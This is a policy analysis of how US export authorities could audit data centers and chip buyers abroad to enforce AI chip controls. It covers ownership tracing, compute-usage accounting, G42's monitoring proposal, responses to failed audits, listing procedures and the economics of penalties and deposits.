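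"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about as fast as an H100, has a TPP of 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. According to Morrison Foerster, linked sites count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

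The license requirement for later changes of use applies even if the current holder had no part in the original export, so it should cover many of the chips that Malaysia and Singapore imported before BIS required licenses for them.

Operators that were already selling this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind are contestable. The public suspicion about Megaspeed is mainly that its hardware went to China, so the case is not a clear example of such an arrangement. But even a complete count of the servers Megaspeed kept would not show who had rented them.

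The rule exempts *commercial recommender systems*, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees.

It also creates a reporting duty, though for a different purpose. The exemption for American-headquartered buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three newly listed countries depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them. The exemption applies only to the country-based requirement, so an American-owned data center in Malaysia would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

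To apply the rule to a particular data center, an auditor has to establish:

- which company is behind each account, including accounts that belong to a reseller's customers;
- how much computing power the covered companies could use at the same time, at one site and across linked sites;
- whether work described as a recommender system really is one;
- what the exporter or operator knew about the customer.

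BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to access for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s from the same site, they are over the threshold together but not separately. Until BIS settles how to count them, auditors should report both the figure for each customer and the combined total.

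An audit can change what the operator knows. For example, once an auditor has told an operator in writing that a customer has a Chinese parent company, the operator can hardly claim ignorance later.

### Tracing an account to its parent company

Suppose a company in Jakarta rents 1,000 chips from the Johor data center and says it does drug research. The auditor asks the operator for the company's registration number, owners and directors, then gets the official records directly from the business registry. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using auditors with local expertise for this work, because some registries are hard to use and customers can falsify the records they supply.

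The registry shows that a holding company in Singapore owns the Jakarta company. If a Shenzhen firm owns 60 percent of the holding company, the ultimate parent is probably Chinese and the operator needs a license. If the firm owns 40 percent, it is less clear whether the operator needs one. BIS expects data centers to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control", and a 40 percent owner that appoints the directors may well be in control.

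In September 2025, BIS issued another rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they majority-own. BIS also warned that a significant minority stake or shared board members were red flags that exporters should resolve, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. It later suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, unless it extends the suspension, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

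Companies preparing for the ownership rule ran into problems that chip auditors will also face. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) found that no commercial screening tool could add up stakes held by owners on different government lists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may prohibit companies from obtaining some of the ownership data. Auditors can't override those laws, but an operator can refuse to rent more than 750 H100s to any customer that won't show who its owners are, which leaves the customer to find a lawful way to do so.

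Ownership records can also mislead even when they are accurate. A company may move its legal seat to Singapore while its managers and engineers stay in Shenzhen. The auditor should also look at who pays the bill, who has administrator rights on the account and where those people log in from. These checks will mostly catch careless customers, because a customer can pay through another firm and disguise where its staff log in from.

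Resellers are a bigger gap. If the Johor operator rents its chips in bulk to a Singapore reseller, the operator's records may identify only the reseller, although the rule covers indirect access. Operators could close the gap by renting only to resellers that agree by contract to identify their customers and open the same records to auditors.

### Measuring how much a customer used

Avellar and Grunewald propose *compute provisioning audits*, which add up the computing work a cloud company supplies to each customer. The company would combine its bills with *allocation logs*, which record the account that had each chip and when, and report the totals twice a year. The calculation is:

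*compute = peak speed × utilization × time × number of chips*

A chip's utilization is the share of its peak speed that it achieves. It is always below 100 percent in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

For the Jakarta customer, assume that each of the 1,000 chips has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilization of 40 percent. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

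10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

Utilization is the least certain input. At 20 percent the total would be half as large, and at 60 percent it would be 50 percent larger. If the operator doesn't measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would assume a standard value or infer it from power use.

Power readings are a useful check on the other records. The 1,000 chips fill 125 servers, which would use about 900 megawatt-hours in 30 days at 10 kilowatts each. If the meter showed only 300 megawatt-hours, either the chips were idle for much of the month or there were fewer of them than the log recorded. A reading near 900 would confirm heavy use, but it could not reliably distinguish 40 percent utilization from 50 percent.

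The auditor then compares the log with the bill. In this invented example, the price is $3 per chip per hour, and ten of the servers were out of service for five days.

| | Chip-hours | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation log: 1,000 chips for 30 days | 720,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Outage: 80 chips for five days | −9,600 | −$28,800 |
| Expected bill | 710,400 | $2,131,200 |
| Actual bill | 681,600 | $2,044,800 |
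| Unexplained difference | 28,800 | $86,400 |

The difference equals 40 chips, or five servers, running all month. The operator may have supplied them free as spares, and if so, they should appear in the contract. Alternatively, someone else may have used them, in which case the log lists the wrong account. The outage also lowers the estimate of the customer's computing work, but only by about 1 percent.

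An auditor can't tell from a bill alone whether a customer exceeded the BIS threshold, because the threshold is in TPP, which measures the computing power a customer has at one moment, and a bill records use over time. A bill for 720,000 chip-hours could mean 1,000 chips for 30 days, which is 16 million TPP, or 500 chips for 60 days, which is 8 million. The auditor needs the allocation log to find the largest number of chips the customer had at once.

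The threshold also doesn't limit how much work a customer can do in total. A Chinese company that rented exactly 750 of these chips for a year would stay within it and could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times as many as the Jakarta customer performed in its month.

An operator that wanted to hide a customer could leave it out of the records. To detect this, the auditor should compare the recorded use with the capacity of the whole site. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the customers' records account for 6 million and idle or broken chips for 480,000, then 720,000 have no known user, which is enough for a hidden customer to run 1,000 chips for the full 30 days. The operator could disguise the gap by reporting those chips as idle, but the power meter would show far more electricity than idle chips need.

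### What the records reveal about purpose

For the most part, the remote-access rule applies regardless of how the chips are used. If the Jakarta company has a Chinese parent and rents 1,000 chips, the operator needs a license whether the company uses them to design medicines or missiles. But purpose matters under other rules. Avellar and Grunewald point out that Americans who help train an AI model may need a license if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from an arms-embargoed country.

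| Record | What the auditor learns about the Jakarta customer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Business registry and accounts | It is a real drug-research company with 40 employees | Whether it is doing the work for somebody else |
| Contract and bill | It pays about $2 million a month | Where the money comes from |
| Allocation log | It used the 1,000 chips together for 30 days | What they were calculating |
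| Utilization and power records | The chips were steadily busy, as they would be when training a large model | Whether the model designs medicines, designs toxins or writes software |
| Code and data | What the job was | Whether the customer showed the auditor everything |

Comparing a customer's computing bill with its finances may be the most useful check here. A drug-research company could plausibly need 1,000 chips, but one with $5 million in yearly revenue could not normally afford to spend $2 million a month on them. Investors might be paying, but the company should be able to name them. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of a customer's business as low in effectiveness, which seems right if the check considers only the customer's industry. Checking its finances too would make deception harder, because a front company would also need convincing accounts.

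The exemption for recommender systems will require auditors to judge purpose more directly. An operator could say that a Chinese shopping company uses 5,000 chips only to recommend products. Usage records offer some clues, because demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of shoppers, while training a large language model can keep chips busy day and night for weeks. But companies also train their recommender systems, and the same chips can do both jobs. BIS could make the exemption easier to check by requiring operators to keep exempt work on separate servers. The auditor could then at least compare the number of servers with the number of shoppers.

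### Front companies, split orders and small jobs

A determined customer can defeat most of these checks by working through a front company. If a Chinese AI developer secretly paid the Jakarta company to train a model, the registry, the contract and the power records could all be genuine. Network records might show a large transfer to China at the end of the month, but the developer could send the model through a third country or carry it out on a drive.

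Another option is to divide the work between providers. A Chinese company that wants 1,200 H100s could rent 600 from each of two unrelated operators. Each would supply 9.6 million TPP, which is below the threshold, although the total is 19.2 million. Splitting the chips is inconvenient for training one large model, because they have to exchange data constantly and a slow connection between sites would delay them. It is much less of a problem for separate experiments or for running trained models.

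Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. Every operator could instead report its large customers' ultimate parents and peak chip use to BIS, which would add up the totals without revealing operators' clients to their competitors. The reporting threshold would have to be well below 12 million TPP, or neither half of the divided order would be reported. Even then, the total would be right only if both operators had identified the same parent.

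Some dangerous work uses too little computing power for these checks to detect. Eight chips running for a week at the same speed and utilization would perform about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the Jakarta customer's total, and cost about $4,000. That could be enough to adapt an existing biology model for a harmful purpose. A threshold low enough to include such jobs would also include a huge number of ordinary customers. As Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, people with harmful aims might also find enough computing power at home. Auditing exported chips is therefore a poor defense against such small-scale misuse, though a better one against large training projects.

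### How much of a customer's work to inspect

Reading a customer's code and data would reveal more about what the computing power is used for than any other check. It would also expose trade secrets, medical records and unreleased AI models to the auditor, and to anyone who broke into the auditor's systems. Some customers encrypt their work so that even the operator can't read it, and a general duty to inspect content would force them to give up that protection.

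Bills and logs are sensitive too, because a competitor could learn from them that a company had just started training a large model. Avellar and Grunewald rate provisioning audits as "relatively invasive" and suggest limiting them to heavy users in high-risk places. They recommend reviewing the threshold for checks of a customer's business from time to time, or tying it to how much computing power the world produces each year. A fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary customers as chips improve.

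The best compromise is for routine audits to identify the large customers and record how much computing power they use, without examining what they compute. Smaller customers could appear under code numbers, and the auditor could still add up the site's total use. Auditors would ask to see code or data only when they had specific evidence of a violation, and only with the customer's consent or a court order. Some harmful projects would escape notice. But inspecting content would also miss anything a customer chose to hide, so the modest gain would not justify reading every customer's work.

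Operators can also make later changes to their logs detectable without revealing the contents. Each day, the operator could send BIS a *hash* of the log, a short code calculated from its entire contents. BIS could not learn anything about the customers from the hash, but if the operator later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hash. An operator could still enter false information before sending the hash.

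### G42's proposal to monitor its own chips

G42, one of the two Gulf companies with American approval to buy Blackwell chips, has proposed its own monitoring system. In a statement carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company says that the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance programme approved under Commerce Department guidelines, will govern those chips. In February 2026, G42 released details of a more ambitious "assurance framework" (The National, 2026). It presents the framework as a model for countries in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that the United Arab Emirates has joined.

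Under the plan, G42 would screen staff, restrict who can enter its buildings and systems, separate regulated computing from other work, and log activity continuously, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. It would also use cryptography to track computing use down to individual *tokens*, which in AI are usually the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* adds that the system would check the chips' location and continuously show how they are used. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the system could be "unprecedented" and assure American policymakers that restricted users had no access.

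Continuous records of this kind would be much better than a bill that an auditor sees twice a year. Token counts could show how heavily each account used a language model, and a sudden increase would be easy to spot. But they don't show what the text was about, and G42 would still need ownership checks to identify a Chinese company behind an approved customer.

G42 also has an interest in the results, because its future chip supply depends on American approval. The announced framework describes what the company intends to build, so Helberg's praise is for an untested design. BIS should receive the records directly, and independent auditors should test whether they are complete. For example, an auditor could arrange for an approved customer to run a job on 16 chips for exactly six hours without telling G42 it was a test. Accurate records would show 96 chip-hours under that customer's account.

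## What should follow a failed check

If a cloud company in Malaysia can't show auditors ten of its servers, the servers may have been sent for repair, moved to a warehouse or smuggled to Shenzhen. The auditors usually can't tell which on the day of the visit, so BIS needs responses that fit what the auditors know at each stage and that it can reverse if the servers turn up.

Its current ratings are too coarse for this. Under the definitions given by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, a company whose government canceled the visit gets the same "unverified" rating as one that has lost 80 chips.

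### Four outcomes and their consequences

A chip audit can end in four ways, each of which calls for different treatment. The examples in the table are invented and concern a site that should hold 10,000 chips.

| Outcome | Example | Immediate response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy explained | The manufacturer confirms that 30 unregistered chips are replacements | Correct the register | Visit again sooner than planned |
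| Audit not completed | The operator won't open one of its halls | Return within days and hold new deliveries | Treat it as a refusal and suspend the license |
| Chips missing | Ten servers with 80 chips never reached the company's second site | Suspend deliveries, count the chips at all the company's sites, and give the serial numbers to customs and the manufacturer | Revoke the license and seek a fine |
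| Diversion proven | Messages and shipping records show that the company sold the servers to a firm in Shenzhen | Revoke the license and bar further sales | Fine the company and prosecute the people responsible |

BIS should require more evidence for actions that would do more harm if taken by mistake. Holding a delivery for a week does little harm to an honest company, so BIS should be able to do it just because inspectors found a locked door. Revoking a license could ruin the company, so BIS should first give it a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to find the chips or document what happened to them. The company should have to provide the explanation, since it has the records.

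Finding that chips are missing doesn't show who took them. An employee may have stolen them without the company's owners knowing. The company could still lose its license for failing to look after the chips, but a criminal conviction requires proof that a particular person broke the law willfully.

The response should also depend on how many chips are unaccounted for. If a company with 10,000 chips at a site can't prove that 15 dead ones reached a recycler, BIS could charge it a set amount and require it to return failed chips to the manufacturer in future. Stopping all deliveries to the site would be excessive.

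BIS's regulations let it suspend deliveries quickly by telling an exporter directly that sales to a particular company need a license, without first putting the company on a public list. The suspension should begin automatically when the auditor files the report, because BIS staff have sometimes left bad results for months without following up. It should also apply to chips already in transit. When BIS listed 31 Chinese organizations in October 2022, it let shipments already under way continue for a month, which would be long enough to deliver a large order of servers.

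### The Unverified List and the Entity List

BIS has two public lists that it could use after a failed chip audit. The *Unverified List* names foreign companies and institutions whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. American companies may still sell to them, but they can't use license exceptions, and they must file electronic export data for every physical shipment that is subject to US export rules.

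The listed company must also sign a statement before it receives anything that doesn't need a license. The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* requires the company to use this statement to declare the end use and final destination, promise not to pass the goods to a barred user, and agree to cooperate with checks on any goods under US export rules from its transactions in the past five years.

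That last promise could help with chips for which BIS issued no license. If a Singaporean company bought 5,000 chips in 2024 and BIS later tried and failed to check them, it could list the company. The company would then have to agree to checks on the chips to keep receiving American goods that need no license, such as ordinary network equipment.

A listing can also do more commercial damage than its legal restrictions alone would. Screening software flags companies on the Unverified List, and many sellers avoid them, according to Steptoe's *Recent Unverified List (UVL) Designations in China and Elsewhere*.

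The *Entity List* is much harsher. Companies on it need a license for the goods their entry specifies, often everything under US export rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally starts from a presumption of denial (BIS, 2025). To add a company, BIS needs a majority vote of a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee must have "specific and articulable facts" that give it reasonable cause to believe the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

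The Entity List is the right choice for proven diversion. The Unverified List suits a company that won't let auditors in, though it adds little pressure on a Malaysian buyer that already needs a license for every chip. BIS can put more pressure on that buyer by suspending the license.

Neither list takes away chips that a company already holds, and a smuggler can start again under a new name. A rule extending listings to majority-owned firms would make this somewhat harder, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until January 10, 2027. Even then, a smuggler could avoid the rule by putting the new company in a friend's name.

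### When a government blocks the check

Before October 2022, a foreign government could delay a check indefinitely, and the company it was shielding could usually keep buying. On October 7 of that year, BIS announced a policy with two 60-day periods, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) describes:

1. If the government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS can add the company to the Unverified List.
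2. If the inaction continues for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List that day, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). For companies already on the list, the second period started immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended on December 6.

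Ten days after that date, BIS took 26 Chinese organizations off the Unverified List because it had verified them, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security December 16, 2022* (2022). It also moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. BIS added Yangtze Memory to the Entity List too, but for reasons unrelated to blocked checks, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022).

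BIS removed 27 more Chinese organizations from its Unverified List in August 2023 and four that December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023). One of those four, Ningbo III Lasers, was among the 31 added in October 2022, so it spent 14 months on the list.

BIS credits the policy with getting the Chinese checks scheduled. The timing supports this, since the first 26 removals came before China ended its pandemic quarantine for travelers in January 2023. Easier travel may have contributed to the later removals. The threat failed in Russia, probably because heavy sanctions had already cut most of the trade that a listing would endanger.

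The policy punishes companies for something their government did. BIS addressed this legally by adding that a company may pose a risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". The practical justification is that a company at risk of losing its American suppliers will press its government to allow the visit. That is a reasonable way to get inspectors in, but a listing made on these grounds shouldn't imply that the company diverted anything.

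In August 2026 the regulations still allowed BIS to put a company on the Unverified List because its government had prevented a check. BIS added 18 names to the list in April 2025, five of them in China, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025). It is unclear whether BIS still applies the policy's two 60-day periods. They come from a memorandum, so BIS could stop applying them without changing any regulation.

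The threat of the Entity List has also become less credible for Chinese companies. BIS made no additions to the list in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved more than 100 additions, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June to speed up decisions on the list, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). A faster process would make little difference if the administration didn't want to act.

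Four months is far too long to wait when chips are involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should hold deliveries from the first refusal and use the lists as later steps. It could also pressure the host country's government directly. In its November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls. Those measures would also hurt honest companies, so they make more sense against a government that repeatedly blocks audits than after one canceled visit.

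### Profit, penalty and the chance of getting caught

The $50 million order that resold for $103 million would contain 1,000 chips at $50,000 each, the price implied by Aarne and Grunewald's cost estimate. The gain would be $53,000 per chip before expenses.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to Peters (2026). Based on the purchase price, that comes to $100 million for the order, or $100,000 per chip. A smuggler who gets caught may have to pay this but can often keep the resale money, because it is already in an account that American courts can't reach. In that case,

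*expected profit = gain − chance of getting caught × penalty actually paid*

The table applies this formula at detection rates of 25 percent (the central value in Epoch AI's model) and 95 percent (the target for audits). The shell company in the example has only $1 million in assets, or $1,000 per chip.

| Smuggler | Penalty paid per chip | Expected profit at 25% detection | Expected profit at 95% detection |
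|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $100,000 | $28,000 | −$42,000 |
| Established company, with the maximum fine doubled | $200,000 | $3,000 | −$137,000 |
| Shell company | $1,000 | $52,750 | $52,050 |
| Shell company that paid a $60,000 deposit per chip | $61,000 | $37,750 | −$4,950 |

Audits deter diversion only if somebody can collect the penalty. For an established company that pays its fine in full, diversion stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 53 percent. But if BIS could expect to collect only half the fine, the company would still expect to gain $5,500 per chip even if the chance of getting caught were 95 percent.

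Peters told Congress that the current maximum fine is too low to deter violations. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would raise it to four times the transaction's value (second row of the table). *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (CSIS, 2026) reports that higher fines were still pending in Congress in September 2026.

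BIS can collect large sums from large companies. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum in its case, for sending chipmaking machines to a company on the Entity List. The design software company Cadence paid BIS $95 million in another case. Both have offices, customers and bank accounts that American authorities can reach. A shell company has little to lose, so doubling its fine would not deter it.

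Prison could deter the people behind a shell company, but only if the police can arrest them. One of the three men charged in the Supermicro case in March 2026 is still a fugitive, and so is the Chinese executive whom prosecutors added in December.

### Deposits, liable resellers and smaller deliveries

A deposit would make a shell company put money at risk before it got the chips. An escrow agent could hold the money and return it if the chips passed their audits. If audits had a 95 percent chance of detecting diversion, the deposit would have to exceed about $56,000 per chip to make diversion unprofitable, which is more than the chip cost. A $60,000 deposit would cost an honest buyer borrowing at 8 percent $4,800 per chip each year. That is a heavy burden, so BIS should reserve full deposits for new buyers without substantial assets and reduce them as the resale premium falls.

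Making resellers liable for diversion would put the penalty on a company that has something to lose. Imagine a distributor that earns $5 million on a $50 million order and would owe $100 million if the buyer diverted the chips. If it thought there was a 5 percent chance of diversion and a 95 percent chance that auditors would notice, its expected loss would be $4.75 million, almost as much as its profit. It would then have a strong reason to inspect the buyer, demand a deposit or refuse the sale.

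BIS has already penalized a company for what happened to goods after delivery. Exyte Management agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within the importing country to companies on the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) notes that the case covered even EAR99 goods, the least restricted category. But making a reseller pay without proof that it knew or should have known about the diversion would go further and might require a new law. Resellers might also turn away small honest buyers. If the reseller were a shell company, the liability would have to pass to the distributor or server maker that supplied it.

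Smaller deliveries would limit what a new buyer could steal. If BIS released 100 of the 1,000 chips first and the rest only after a successful audit, a shell company that sold the first batch would gain $5.3 million instead of $53 million. An established company that did the same would risk its future supply. If it expected a $10,000 profit on each of 10,000 further chips, losing them would cost it $100 million, as much as the maximum fine, without BIS having to collect anything.

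Staged delivery is probably the best of the three to start with, because BIS could write it into licenses and honest buyers would lose only time. A smuggler could respond by setting up ten companies, so BIS would have to look for shared owners, addresses and sources of money.

### Wrongful findings and appeals

Even careful auditors will sometimes accuse an honest company. If 1 percent of 6,000 visits a year ended in a false alarm, 60 companies would wrongly have their deliveries suspended. A month's delay to 1,000 chips would cost the operator about $2.2 million in revenue if each chip would have rented for $3 an hour.

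Companies have limited ways to challenge a listing. BIS can add a company to either list without seeking comments first, which prevents a smuggler from stocking up but means an honest company can object only afterwards. A company on the Unverified List can send BIS a written request for removal with evidence that it is legitimate. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement makes the decision, which is final within BIS. BIS normally has to complete a check before removing the company, though it may accept other proof if the company's government is blocking the visit.

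Chip audits could offer a quicker and fairer appeal because the disputed facts are often simple. BIS should tell the company which serial numbers are missing and let it request a second inspection by a different audit firm within five working days. An official who wasn't involved in the first decision should then review both reports. A suspension should expire after 30 days unless BIS renews it with written reasons, but days when the company withholds records or refuses entry shouldn't count toward the 30.

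If the company wins, BIS should correct the register and tell every supplier that received the hold. A right to compensation would make auditors more careful, but it could make BIS reluctant to act on good evidence. Paying for the second inspection and returning any deposit with interest would be a reasonable compromise.

### Recovering the chips

Officials seldom get diverted chips back. Sun Microsystems recovered a computer from China in 1997 after the Chinese government helped trace the buyer, but selling export-controlled AI chips is legal inside China, and American officials can't seize them there. BIS enforcement reported $81 million in criminal forfeitures for fiscal 2025, but that total covers all kinds of export cases, and forfeiting a smuggler's money doesn't recover the chips.

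Even outside China, the United States has not always tried to recover chips. The Commerce Department's May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad let companies keep operating components they had already bought, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

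BIS could require a buyer that loses its license to return the chips or sell them to an approved company. That would work for chips still in Malaysia, with help from Malaysian courts if the buyer refused. For chips already in China, the manufacturer can refuse repairs and software support, and a public serial number check would make the chips harder to resell elsewhere. These measures reduce the chips' value, but the new holder can keep using them until they fail.

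Detection mostly protects the chips that BIS hasn't yet released for export. If a smuggler received 1,000 chips a month and auditors visited at random, every two months on average, about 2,000 chips would be gone before the auditors noticed. Stopping deliveries then would keep the smuggler from getting the other 10,000 chips due that year, unless the smuggler could order them through another company.
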